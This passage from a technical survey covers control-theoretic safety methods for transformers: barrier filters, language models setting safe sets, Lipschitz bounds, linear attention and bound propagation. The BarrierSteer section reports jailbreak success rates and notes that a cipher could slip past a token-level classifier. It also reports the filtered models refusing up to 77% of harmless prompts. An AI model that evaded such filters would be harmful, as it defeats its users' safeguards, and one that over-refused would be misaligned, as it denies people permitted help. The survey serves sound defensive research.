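Writing the barrier function is riskier than writing the safe set, because many functions describe the same set but permit different commands. Both h = d - 0.5 and its cube are non-negative exactly when the robot is at least half a metre away. At d = 0.7 m and γ = 0.2, the first permits a speed of 0.4 m/s and the cube permits only 0.14 m/s. The function may also not be a control barrier function. For example, h = d - 0.5 is not one for the robot that needs half a metre to stop.

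In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a language model write only the safe set and an estimator's settings, including its initial guess. Their example is a simulated car that must stay in its lane on a road with unknown friction. A separate controller chooses the commands in real time, while the language model works between runs, so its speed does not matter.

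The certificate limits the fall of a probability. Let Ψ be the probability that the car stays in the safe set for a fixed number of future steps, given its state and the current belief about friction. With a target of 1 - ε, time steps of length Δt and a constant a, the simplest version of the condition is

expected Ψ(next) - (1 - ε) ≥ (1 - aΔt)(Ψ(now) - (1 - ε)).

This is the barrier condition with Ψ - (1 - ε) in place of h. By the theorem, if Ψ starts above the target and every command satisfies the condition, the expected value of Ψ never falls below the target.

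The theorem's guarantee is about the expected value of Ψ, so with a target of 90%, half the runs could have a Ψ of 100% and the other half 80%. Ψ also depends on the belief about friction. If the language model is confident that an icy road is dry, Ψ can be high while the car is in danger, and the theorem still holds. The safe set can be wrong too. If a user asks for a sporty ride and the model allows 10 m of sideways deviation, a car 8 m from the lane centre counts as safe. Finally, the theorem assumes that the car starts safe enough and that a suitable command exists at every step. In tests without a language model, 71 of 108 combinations of settings were so demanding that no method reached a safety probability of 30%.

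To test the effect of a false belief, Wang and colleagues had users insist that an icy road was dry. The true friction coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.4. After the first run, the language model received the driving data and another mistaken instruction. The table gives the average friction values and the share of time the car spent within 3 m of the lane centre.

| Language model | Initial guess, run 1 | Estimate after run 1 | Within 3 m, run 1 | Initial guess, run 2 | Within 3 m, run 2 |
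|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.82 | 0.35 | 94% | 0.58 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.36 | 100% | 0.56 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.90 | 0.35 | 98% | 0.84 | 100% |

The estimator did most of the correcting. With all three models, it brought the friction value close to its true value during the first run, whereas DeepSeek-Chat still wrote 0.84 for the second run. The estimator can't correct a wrong safe set in the same way, because no sensor measures what the user meant.

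An engineer can limit the damage by keeping a hand-written rule that the language model may tighten but not loosen. For the wall robot, the software would use the larger of 0.5 m and the distance the model writes. If the model raises the limit to 1.5 m when the robot is at 0.8 m, the robot is outside the new safe set, and the proof for that set does not apply until the robot has backed away to 1.5 m. The proof for the 0.5 m limit holds throughout.

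## Placing a transformer after the safe controller

Even a filter with the right rule and the true state protects the robot only if the motors receive the command it issues. If a transformer sits after the filter, for example to smooth jerky motion, the motors receive the transformer's output instead, and the proof covers only the filter's command. This is the hardest position for the proof because no verified component follows the transformer to correct its output.

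### What a change to the command costs

Suppose the filter caps the wall robot's speed at 2h, and the transformer then changes the speed by at most 0.1 m/s. In the worst case the motors receive 2h + 0.1, so

h(next) = h - 0.1(2h + 0.1) = 0.8h - 0.01.

The sloping floor led to the same equation, so the robot can again come up to 5 cm too close to the wall. Tightening the filter to u ≤ 2h - 0.1 again restores the full distance, but the robot may then stop up to 10 cm short of the limit, as it did when the filter allowed for a 5 cm error in the estimated distance.

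If the transformer can change the command by up to δ, the filter must require u ≤ 2h - δ. This works up to δ = 1 m/s, where the filter must command full reverse at the half-metre line. For a robot arm with the barrier condition a·u ≥ b, a change of length δ can lower the left side by at most |a|δ, so the tightened condition is a·u ≥ b + |a|δ.

Software has to limit the difference between the model's output and the filter's command. It can compute this difference, clip it to 0.1 m/s either way and add it back to the command, and the bound then holds for any transformer. Clipping only the model's output to the range from -1 to 1 m/s would still let the model turn full reverse into full speed ahead, a change of 2 m/s that no tightening can compensate for. A robot at the half-metre line would then move 10 cm closer to the wall per step and hit it after half a second. A small Lipschitz constant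 does not guarantee the bound either, since a model that outputs 1 m/s for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

A second filter after the model is usually a better remedy than tightening. It passes on the smaller of the model's output and 2h. This puts the transformer upstream again, so the original proof applies without requiring a bound on the model or extra distance from the wall. Tightening is still useful when the engineer can't intercept the output, for example because the model runs inside a sealed motor unit. The bound on the change must then come from a proof about the model itself.

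If a downstream transformer misses its deadline, the software can send the filter's command directly. This counts as changing the command by zero, so the tightened filter's proof still covers it.

### Treating a language model as the plant

A second filter needs a formula that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, and nobody has such a formula for text. Researchers have therefore placed barrier filters inside language models, where they act on hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. A classifier predicts which hidden states lead to harmful text, and the filter moves the vectors into the region classified as safe. Any later layers and the choice of the next token come after the filter.

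*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats the depth of the network as time. If each layer changes the tokens' vectors only slightly, the sequence of layers approximates a differential equation. The rescaling in each layer keeps every vector on the surface of an ellipsoid. The method puts one extra token in front of the prompt and lets a controller steer that token's vector freely through the layers, while all other vectors follow the model's own equations.

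The model predicts the next token from the last vector in the sequence. A classifier gives the resulting text a toxicity score, and the barrier function is

h = θ - (toxicity score),

where θ is the highest permitted score. The controller cannot change h directly, because it moves the first vector and h depends on the last. It can only change how the last vector moves, through attention. A robot with inertia has the same difficulty, since its motor changes the speed first and the distance only later. The solution is a second barrier function,

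h1 = (rate of change of h) + kh, with k > 0.

While h1 is non-negative, h falls at a rate of at most kh, so h never becomes negative. The controller can keep h1 non-negative because its input directly affects the rate of change of h1.

The theorem has two main conditions. The toxicity score must respond to small movements of the last vector, except well inside the safe set. The controller must also be able to push the last vector in any direction by moving the first. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the second condition holds for almost all attention matrices. It can fail only where a certain determinant is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of the matrices and is non-zero for at least one choice of them, so its zeros form a set of measure zero.

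Rodríguez Abella and colleagues do not design a controller or run experiments, and their equations are an idealisation. They explain that a differential equation can match a layered network as closely as desired if the network has enough layers and each makes a small enough change, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers. Standard transformers also rescale their vectors slightly differently, and it is only conjectured that the vectors then stay on a comparable surface.

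### A filter that keeps a margin

The theorem allows the toxicity score to come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep h above a margin ε by using a barrier Lyapunov function. One example is

V(h) = log(h / (h - ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. Their filter makes V decay towards its value at a target clearance h_c, which is larger than ε. V therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting value and its value at h_c. This means that h never falls below the smaller of its own starting value and h_c, and so never reaches ε.

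The proof assumes that

- the classifier is smooth (if the filter uses a smooth substitute that differs from the real classifier by up to η, the guaranteed margin shrinks by η),
- both conditions of the earlier theorem hold throughout the region the vectors pass through,
- h starts above ε, and if it starts below h_c, it is already rising fast enough,
- the controller's input can be arbitrarily large and changes continuously.

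The second assumption needs a separate check for every trained model. As Singh and colleagues point out, the matrices that fail may differ from state to state, so a particular model may fail at some state even if almost all matrices pass at each state. Similarly, for any number x, almost every number p differs from x, but no p differs from every x.

They handle disturbances in the same way as the tightened wall filter. Suppose the input that reaches the first token differs from the intended one by a vector of length at most δ. Let L be the largest effect that an input of length one can have on the rate of change of h1. Adding Lδ to the filter's constraint preserves the full guarantee. Without this tightening, h still stays above ε if it starts high enough and δ is within a disturbance budget δ*. In the version they simulated,

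δ* = w/L,

where w is the fastest rise in h that the filter ever demands between ε and h_c. The guaranteed clearance shrinks as δ grows. The budget covers only errors in the controller's input. For errors in the transformer equations, Singh and colleagues sketch an argument but claim no theorem.

The simulated transformer has two tokens and one attention head, and each vector is a point on a circle. The toxicity score measures how far the last vector points away from a fixed safe direction. The score's threshold was 0.5, ε was 0.1 and h_c was 0.3. Over 150 undisturbed trials, the score's closest approach to the threshold had a median of 0.080 with the earlier barrier filter and 0.340 with the new one. Neither filter let the score cross the threshold.

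However, h fell below ε in 1.3% of trials with the new filter, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect the cause is that the simulation updates the input in steps while the proof assumes continuous updates, but they have not tested this with shorter steps. The new filter also needed much larger inputs, with a root-mean-square size of 24.2 compared with 0.43. The proof allows inputs of any size, but an intervention in a real model may have a limit. Under an adversarial disturbance of up to 0.10, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of trials, down from 55% with the earlier filter. At 0.20, the figures were 65% and 78%. These tests used the filter without tightening. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

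### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply a barrier filter to real language models. Their method, BarrierSteer, treats each token as a time step, instead of each layer. For each new token, a small neural network computes a score c(z) for the hidden state z at layer 20, where a non-negative score means safe. They trained this network on responses labelled safe or unsafe. Every token gets the label of its whole response, so even the polite opening words of a harmful response count as unsafe.

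The change in the hidden state since the previous token serves as the proposed command. If it violates the barrier condition, BarrierSteer replaces it with the nearest change v that satisfies

∇c(z)·v + k c(z) ≥ 0,

and adds v to the previous hidden state. As with the robot arm, a single linear constraint gives a formula for the solution. A correction takes 2.4 ms per token, compared with 140 to 191 ms for the closest earlier method, which searches for a safe hidden state by gradient descent.

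BarrierSteer can also combine several barriers into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them, so if the combined function is non-negative, all of them are. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm. For the model Qwen2-1.5B, a single barrier reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

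They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The table shows percentages first without BarrierSteer, then with it. The static attacks come from nine standard methods, while the adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Static attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
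|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 53.0 | 28.0 / 32.0 | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 0.8 | 74.0 / 19.6 | 20.4 / 21.0 | 64.2 / 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 1.3 | 72.0 / 1.6 | 41.6 / 43.4 | 20.9 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 0.7 | 62.0 / 24.8 | 27.6 / 29.4 | 24.9 / 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks. The harmful requests in this test were new to the classifier, but its training data included all nine attack methods. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, although that result varied widely between runs.

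Qwen2-1.5B solved only about half as many maths problems with BarrierSteer as without it, and steering at a tenth of the strength did not help. Tran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness. Raising the steering strength k from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts.

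### Why a safe hidden state can still lead to unsafe text

BarrierSteer's theorem covers only one correction at a time. It assumes that the filter determines how the hidden state moves, but the next hidden state depends on which token the model selects and what the layers then compute from it. No equation links one step to the next, so the induction used for the wall robot cannot be repeated here. The corrected state may also still be unsafe, because at k = 0.01 the condition only requires a negative score to move about 1% closer to zero.

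Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee, for two reasons. The first is that it uses a learned classifier to judge safety. The classifier was trained on a finite number of examples and cannot certify every hidden state the model might produce. Relying on a transformer to observe the state raises the same problem, but a distance estimate can be calibrated against the true distance, and there is no agreed measure of harm for calibrating a judgment about a hidden state.

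The second reason is that a hidden state the classifier judges safe can still produce unsafe text, because later layers and token selection act on it. Neither remedy for the wall robot carries over directly. Tightening the filter would require a bound on how much the later computation can change the meaning of the text, and no measure of that change exists. Steering can make harmful text rare, but softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so choosing the hidden state cannot rule out harmful text by itself.

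Silvestre and colleagues' design leaves less room for this, because the controller acts all the way to the last layer and only token selection follows. But their classifier scores the text with the predicted next token added, and random sampling may select a different token.

### Filtering the next token

A filter can also act after the last layer, on the probabilities of the next token. Silvestre and colleagues contrast their approach with CBF-LLM, a filter of this kind by Miyaoka and Inoue. Suppose such a filter computes h from the whole text so far and checks what h would be after each candidate token. If h is 0.30 now and γ = 0.2, the filter permits a token only if it leaves h at 0.24 or more. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and would lead to h = 0.10, 0.28 and 0.35. The filter removes the first and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.75 and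 0.25, so the random draw can select only a permitted token.

The induction works again in this setting. The state is the text and the command is the token, and the filter has exact access to both. Adding the token produces exactly the text the filter checked. If no candidate passes, the filter can end the text, which leaves h unchanged, like the wall robot standing still. The main practical drawback is slower generation, because the classifier has to score many candidates for each token.

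The proof still shows only that the classifier's score stays within its limit. If a user asks for dangerous instructions in a cipher that the classifier can't decode, every token may pass. The filter then correctly enforces the wrong rule, as it did when a language model wrote 5 cm instead of half a metre.

Dutt (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that filters with limited computing power may be unable to remove all harmful outputs from a language model. In experiments with several models and types of filter, the estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, but levelled off above zero. This limit applies to filters that still let useful text through, since a filter that blocks every answer would reach zero.

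If the text is a command to a machine, an engineer can enforce the speed limit without relying on a classifier to interpret the text. Software can decode "drive forward at 0.9 m/s" into a number and pass it to the ordinary filter, which caps the speed at 2h.

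## Restricting attention to obtain provable bounds

In most of the combinations so far, the proof relies on a bound outside the transformer, provided by a filter, a clip or a bounded factor G_t, so the transformer can use any kind of attention. A few proofs also need a bound on how strongly the model's output responds to its input. An engineer who tests a distance estimator every 2 cm has to know how fast the estimate can change between test points. The learned part of a Youla-REN needs a finite Lipschitz constant. If a model responds to the plant's state and nothing outside the model limits that response, the response must be weak enough to keep the loop stable. For these cases, researchers have changed the attention operation or limited the weights so that a bound holds by construction.

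### The small-gain condition

Suppose a plant with gain 2, which at most doubles the norm of a signal, turns a disturbance w and a correction v into an error y, and a model with gain 0.4 computes the correction from the error. Then

‖y‖ ≤ 2(‖w‖ + ‖v‖) ≤ 2‖w‖ + 0.8‖y‖,

so ‖y‖ ≤ 10‖w‖, and a disturbance with a finite norm leads to an error with a finite norm. (Subtracting 0.8‖y‖ from both sides assumes that ‖y‖ is finite. To justify this, one applies the inequality to the signals up to step t, whose norms are always finite, and then lets t grow.) The argument works whenever the product of the two gains is below 1, which is the small-gain condition. If the model's gain is 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the inequality becomes ‖y‖ ≤ 2‖w‖ + 1.2‖y‖. This holds however large y is, so it proves nothing, and the loop may be stable or unstable.

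For the wall robot with its base controller, e(next) = 0.8e - 0.1v + w. A steady correction of 1 m/s shifts the resting point by 0.1/(1 - 0.8) = 0.5 m, the largest effect a correction of that size can have, so the gain from v to e is 0.5. The condition therefore accepts any correction that the model computes from e with a gain below 2. The correction v = -3e, which made the error grow by 10% per step, has a gain of 3 and fails. The correction v = 3e has the same gain and also fails, even though it gives e(next) = 0.5e and makes the robot settle faster. The gain doesn't depend on the correction's direction, so the condition rejects many stable loops.

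Performance boosting needs the condition only when its model copy is inexact, and the limit is then much looser. Suppose the robot's motor is 20% stronger than the copy assumes. The true equation becomes e(next) = 0.76e - 0.12v + w, while the copy predicts 0.8e - 0.1v, so the reconstructed disturbance is

ŵ = w - 0.04e - 0.02v.

The gain from v to e is still 0.5, so a correction returns to the learned operator multiplied by at most 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.04. The operator can therefore have any gain below 25, whereas the limit is 2 when it receives the error directly.

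A Lipschitz constant provides such a gain if the model's output is zero whenever its input is zero. But a transformer reads a window of past inputs. With a window of 100 readings, each reading affects 100 outputs, so the gain in the 2-norm can be √100 = 10 times the Lipschitz constant. Measuring signals by their largest magnitude avoids the extra factor, but the proof then shows only that the error stays bounded.

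### Bounded but not Lipschitz

Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the value vectors, so its output never exceeds the largest of them, but a tiny change in the input can still move the output a long way within that range. Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and -10, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, its scores for the other two become 1 and -1, and its output jumps to 5.76, about 58 times the change. If the other tokens are 100 and -100, changing the first token by 0.01 moves its output by 57.5, about 5,750 times the change.

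Larger tokens can make this factor arbitrarily large, so softmax attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, credit the general proof to a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the problem to the attention scores, which multiply one function of the input by another.

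Boundedness is enough if the tokens carry only the robot's error. Each value vector is then a fixed matrix times an error, so a single attention layer has a finite gain when we measure signals by their largest magnitude. But tokens that also carry an image or an instruction do not go to zero when the robot reaches its target. We then need a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the output changes with the error while the other inputs stay fixed.

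Such a constant exists if the inputs are bounded. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, restate a result by Castin and colleagues for one attention head with N tokens, each a vector of length at most R. The Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N),

where W_V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. If both have norm 1 and N = 100, the bound is 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10. It also grows with the square root of N, so for an hour of readings at ten per second it is 19 times as large as for 100 readings. Another bound that Meyer and colleagues give does not depend on N but grows exponentially with R². With the same matrices it is 30 for R = 1 and almost 39,000 for R = 2.

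The tokens must stay within the radius. A text model's finite vocabulary ensures this automatically, and software can clip sensor readings to keep them within it. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, so each layer needs its own radius.

### Linear attention as a recurrence

Linear attention drops the exponential. The simplest version keeps a matrix S, which starts at zero, and computes

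S(t) = S(t-1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ,
output(t) = S(t) q(t).

Each product v kᵀ stores a value under its key. Multiplying S by a query returns the sum of all stored values, each scaled by how well its key matches the query. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that attention without the softmax reduces to this operation, and that neural networks of the early 1990s already used the same update.

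The version of attention in *Transformers are RNNs* by Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) passes keys and queries through a function φ with positive outputs. It then divides the output by φ(q)·z, where z is the sum of φ(k) over all tokens so far.

The recurrence has several advantages for a proof. Its memory has a fixed size, whereas softmax attention must keep every past key and value. Every step takes the same computing time, which makes it easier to guarantee that commands arrive on time. In the simplest version, the update contains only sums and products, so a verifier does not have to bound exponentials. An engineer can also apply standard tools for recurrent systems: treat the plant's state and S as one larger state, then look for a Lyapunov function or a forward invariant set. The search may be hard, since S has 4,096 entries per attention head if keys and values have 64 each.

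### Why linear attention is not a certificate

These advantages make a proof easier to attempt, but they do not preserve the safety or stability of the original controller. Linear attention is named for its computing time, which grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, but its output is not a linear function of its input. Keys, values and queries are all matrices times the input, so without normalisation, multiplying every input by c multiplies v kᵀ by c² and the output by c³. Unnormalised linear attention therefore has no finite gain, and it lacks the bound that softmax attention places on its output.

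The state can grow without limit too, because the layer only ever adds to it. Suppose a one-number version of the layer corrects the wall robot, with the error e as key and query and -e as the value. If Q is the sum of all squared errors so far, the correction is -Qe, and without further disturbances

e(next) = (0.8 + 0.1Q) e.

The error shrinks only while Q is below 2. If someone pushes the robot 0.5 m from its target, it returns, and Q settles at about 0.92. But after a second push of the same size, Q passes 2 before the robot is back, and the error then grows. A test with a single push would miss this. Small disturbances that keep the error at about 5 cm also raise Q, by 0.0025 per step, so that it passes 2 after 80 seconds.

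The normalisation that Katharopoulos and colleagues use restores the bound on the output, because the weights are again positive and sum to one. However, z keeps growing, which Schlag and colleagues warn may cause instability. They instead divide each key and query by the sum of its entries. They also change the update so that the layer retrieves the value S currently returns for a key, then moves it part or all of the way towards the new value. This lets the layer correct old entries but does not by itself limit the size of S. For example, if S is a single row, every value is 1, and each unit-length key is perpendicular to the current S, a full update adds the whole key each time. After 100 steps, S has length 10.

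A decay factor does limit the state. Suppose

S(t) = 0.9 S(t-1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ,

and keys, values and queries have length 1. Each step adds a matrix of norm 1, so the norm of S never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and neither does the output.

The layer also has a Lipschitz constant if we further require the software to clip the three vectors to a length of at most 1 and the matrices that produce them to have norms of at most 1. If no input changes by more than δ, each product v kᵀ then changes by at most 2δ, S by at most 20δ, and the output by at most 20δ + 10δ = 30δ. The constant is therefore 30 for sequences of any length, if we measure signals by their largest magnitude. Dividing the output by 20 lowers the constant to 1.5, which is below the wall robot's limit of 2.

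This certificate depends on the decay, the clipping and the weight limits. The recurrence only makes the calculation shorter. The decay also limits memory. At ten steps per second, only 0.5% of a stored value remains after five seconds, so an instruction would have to be repeated or stored elsewhere. In variants that let the network choose the decay factor at each step, the bound holds only if the software keeps that factor below a fixed number less than 1.

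A brief literature search found no closed-loop safety or stability proofs that use linear attention, though such work may exist under another name. Katharopoulos and colleagues tested their layers on image generation and speech recognition, and Schlag and colleagues tested theirs on retrieval, translation and language modelling. The output does not feed back through a physical plant in any of these tasks.

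### State-space models with a prescribed gain

If the proof needs only a bound on the gain, a state-space model can provide one. *L2RU* (Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) describes a layer whose 2-norm gain stays below a number the designer picks before training. The layer is built around a linear recurrence whose matrices do not depend on the input, so making the inputs ten times as large makes the recurrent state ten times as large, whereas in linear attention the state would become a hundred times as large.

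The bound holds for every setting of the trainable parameters. A recurrence with a single number x as its state and output shows how this is possible. If u is the input, x(next) = ax + bu has a gain of |b|/(1 - |a|). The designer can compute a and b from two unrestricted parameters α and β:

a = tanh(α), b = γ(1 - |a|) tanh(β).

The gain is then below γ whatever α and β are, so ordinary gradient descent cannot break the bound.

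*Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) generalises the L2RU construction and applies it to controllers. It is motivated partly by performance boosting with an inexact model copy. For the robot with the stronger motor, any γ up to 25 would work.

Unlike attention, a layer with fixed matrices can't look up a past input by its content. An engineer who wants both this lookup and a provable bound can use the state-space model to produce the stable signal r_t and an unrestricted transformer to supply the bounded factor G_t. With the limit of 25 and a bound of 5 on G_t, for example, γ could be up to 5.

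### Making a transformer Lipschitz

Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant because its scores use a dot product, so several designs replace the dot product. One uses the negative squared distance between query and key. Brau and colleagues report that this makes attention Lipschitz, but with a bound that worsens as the sequence gets longer.

LipsFormer, a 2023 design, changes the whole architecture. It scores tokens by the angle between query and key, and adds only a weighted share of each block's output to the block's input. It also replaces layer normalisation, the usual rescaling step, because that step's gain grows without limit as a token's entries become equal. However, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so a designer cannot fix the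 bound in advance. They add that the official code may make a bound impossible, because it uses zero for the small constant that should keep a denominator away from zero.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, keep the dot product but subtract η times the attention average from the query. If the value and key matrices are suitably tied, this average is the gradient of a convex function of the query. A small enough gradient step on a smooth convex function never moves two points farther apart, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query if η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of a value vector.

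For a fixed context of 0, 10 and -10, the attention average has a slope of 66.7 at a query of 0. With η at its largest permitted value, 2/100 = 0.02, the new layer's slope is 1 - 0.02 × 66.7 = -0.33, which is within the limit of 1 in magnitude.

Furuya and colleagues also prove that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same Lipschitz limits on a bounded set of inputs. But the constant of 1 applies only to changes in the query while the context stays fixed. For changes in the context, they prove that the constant is finite and depends on the range of the inputs and the number of layers. A controller's past measurements are part of the context, so a stability proof would also need a value for this second constant.

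The transformer's ordinary linear layers need limits too. A matrix can magnify the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, or spectral norm. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep this norm at or below 1. The first penalises violations in the training loss, but this only brings the matrix close to the limit. The other two guarantee the bound. One computes the matrix from free parameters; for example, exp(θ - θᵀ) preserves lengths for every square matrix θ. The other uses an optimiser that moves only between permitted matrices.

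These methods work well for convolutional image classifiers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has yet been certified against input changes as large as those that convolutional networks can tolerate.

### How bounds compound with depth

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so twelve layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5¹², or about 130. To keep the bound below the wall robot's limit of 2, each layer's constant would have to be below 1.06.

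Residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, make this difficult. Luo and colleagues show that these connections raise a block's bound from L to 1 + L. Even if every block has a constant of 1, the overall bound doubles with each block and reaches 4,096 after twelve.

Dividing the final output by a constant greater than 1 always lowers the bound. This doesn't change a classifier's prediction, because the highest score remains the highest, but it makes a controller's commands smaller. Reducing a bound from 130 to 2 this way makes every correction 65 times weaker.

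Newhouse and colleagues measured how much keeping the bound small reduces accuracy. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output, so that a block with a constant of 1 no longer raises the bound. They divided the attention scores by the number of entries in a key instead of by the square root of that number, removed layer normalisation, and limited the weight norms throughout training. To compute the bound, they first calculated a maximum size for the vectors in each layer and then combined the layers' sensitivities.

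A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger reference model that may not have been carefully tuned.

The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
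|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 34.8% |
| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text, and its bound is useless for a small-gain proof. The bound is probably far too pessimistic. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a proof cannot rely on this measurement because it covers only that batch. Bounds computed after training, for a limited set of inputs, may be tighter.

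The training method also affects the bound. In small image classifiers, Newhouse and colleagues combined a limit on the weights with Muon, an optimiser whose steps have a known maximum size. Their network had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for a conventionally trained network with the same accuracy, about 45%.

The Shakespeare model is the more encouraging precedent for a controller with a few dozen inputs, which may not need 145 million parameters. However, all the transformers in the study predicted text, so it remains to be shown that a transformer with an equally small bound can control a plant well.

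### What linear attention gives up

Schlag and colleagues explain that linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory, retrieves stored values without interference only if their keys are perpendicular to one another, and that a space with D dimensions has room for only D such keys. Suppose a two-dimensional memory S holds the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). Adding the value 1 under (0.6, 0.8) changes S from (5, 7) to (5.6, 7.8). A query for the first key now returns 5.6 instead of 5, and a query for the third returns 9.6 instead of 1. With 64-dimensional keys and one token per step, the wall robot would exceed this capacity after 6.4 seconds.

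*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for chains of lookups, where each answer determines what to look up next. A robot faces a similar task if it has to find out which tool a job needs, which drawer holds that tool, and which key opens the drawer. In the formal version, the prompt lists the tables for the later lookups first, so a recurrent layer has to store entries before it receives the information that determines which ones matter.

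For a chain of L lookups, L + 1 layers of softmax attention are enough. A network with only L - 1 softmax layers fails, even if 2^(3L²) linear attention layers follow each of them. For L = 2, this means one softmax layer followed by 4,096 linear ones. The theorem covers every linear variant expressible as a recurrence, including Mamba and DeltaNet.

The theorem has little direct bearing on real controllers, because it applies only to extremely long prompts. Let M be the product of the number of attention heads, the dimension of each head and the number of bits per entry. For L = 2, the prompt must have at least M^1024 tokens, which is more than 10^308 even for M = 2. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and leave its practical implications to be tested. In practice, restricting attention may reduce performance only slightly. Katharopoulos and colleagues found that linear attention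 performed about as well as softmax attention in their experiments.

Several recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine linear attention layers with some softmax attention layers. The softmax layers are still a problem for a proof that needs a Lipschitz constant, because even one softmax layer with unbounded inputs leaves the whole network without a Lipschitz bound.

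## Verifying a trained transformer in the loop

An engineer who can't redesign a transformer's attention can instead bound the trained model's outputs over the inputs the plant can produce. This is necessary when the transformer drives the plant directly, with no filter, clip or bounded factor in between. The safety proof then depends on the trained weights, so the engineer has to repeat the check whenever the weights change.

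### Bound propagation

Testing covers one input at a time, while bound propagation, a form of abstract interpretation, covers a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with a range for each input and computes, for each operation in turn, a range that contains every possible result. The final range is called an enclosure of the output. If everything in the enclosure is acceptable, the model is safe for every input in the set. If some of it is not, the check proves nothing, because the network may never produce the unacceptable values, in which case the result is a false alarm.

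Attention is hard to enclose because it multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input. Suppose an attention layer receives two tokens, the wall robot's error e, which lies between -1 and 1 m, and a zero. Each token serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's score with itself is e² and its score with the other is 0, so its weight on itself is

exp(e²) / (exp(e²) + 1).

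This lies between 0.50 and 0.73. The output is the weight times e, which lies between -0.73 and 0.73.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here the query and key both equal e, but interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each, from -1 to 1. It therefore gives their product the range from -1 to 1, although e² is never negative, and the exponential of that product ranges from 0.37 to 2.72. The exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax weight. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator and gets an upper bound of 2.72/1.37 = 1.99, although softmax weights never exceed 1.

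The bounds get looser with depth. If the output enters a second layer of the same kind, again next to a zero token, interval arithmetic bounds the result between -101 and 101, although the true result stays within 0.46 of zero.

Writing the weight as 1/(1 + exp(-e²)), where the score appears only once, narrows its range to between 0.27 and 0.73. The lower end is still too low because of the product e · e.

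### Tighter bounds for attention

Better tools enclose each quantity between linear functions of earlier quantities, so that terms can cancel later. For a product of a query and a key, a method that Shi and colleagues published in 2020 offers two lower bounds. In the example they are

e² ≥ 2e - 1 and e² ≥ -2e - 1,

which hold because (e - 1)² and (e + 1)² are never negative. Taken alone, each falls as low as -3 over the robot's range, which is worse than interval arithmetic. Their average is the constant -1. But if a later layer subtracts 2e from the score, the first bound is ideal. The 2e cancels and leaves -1, the exact minimum of e² - 2e, whereas the average would give -3. The best choice therefore depends on the rest of the network and on the property to be proved.

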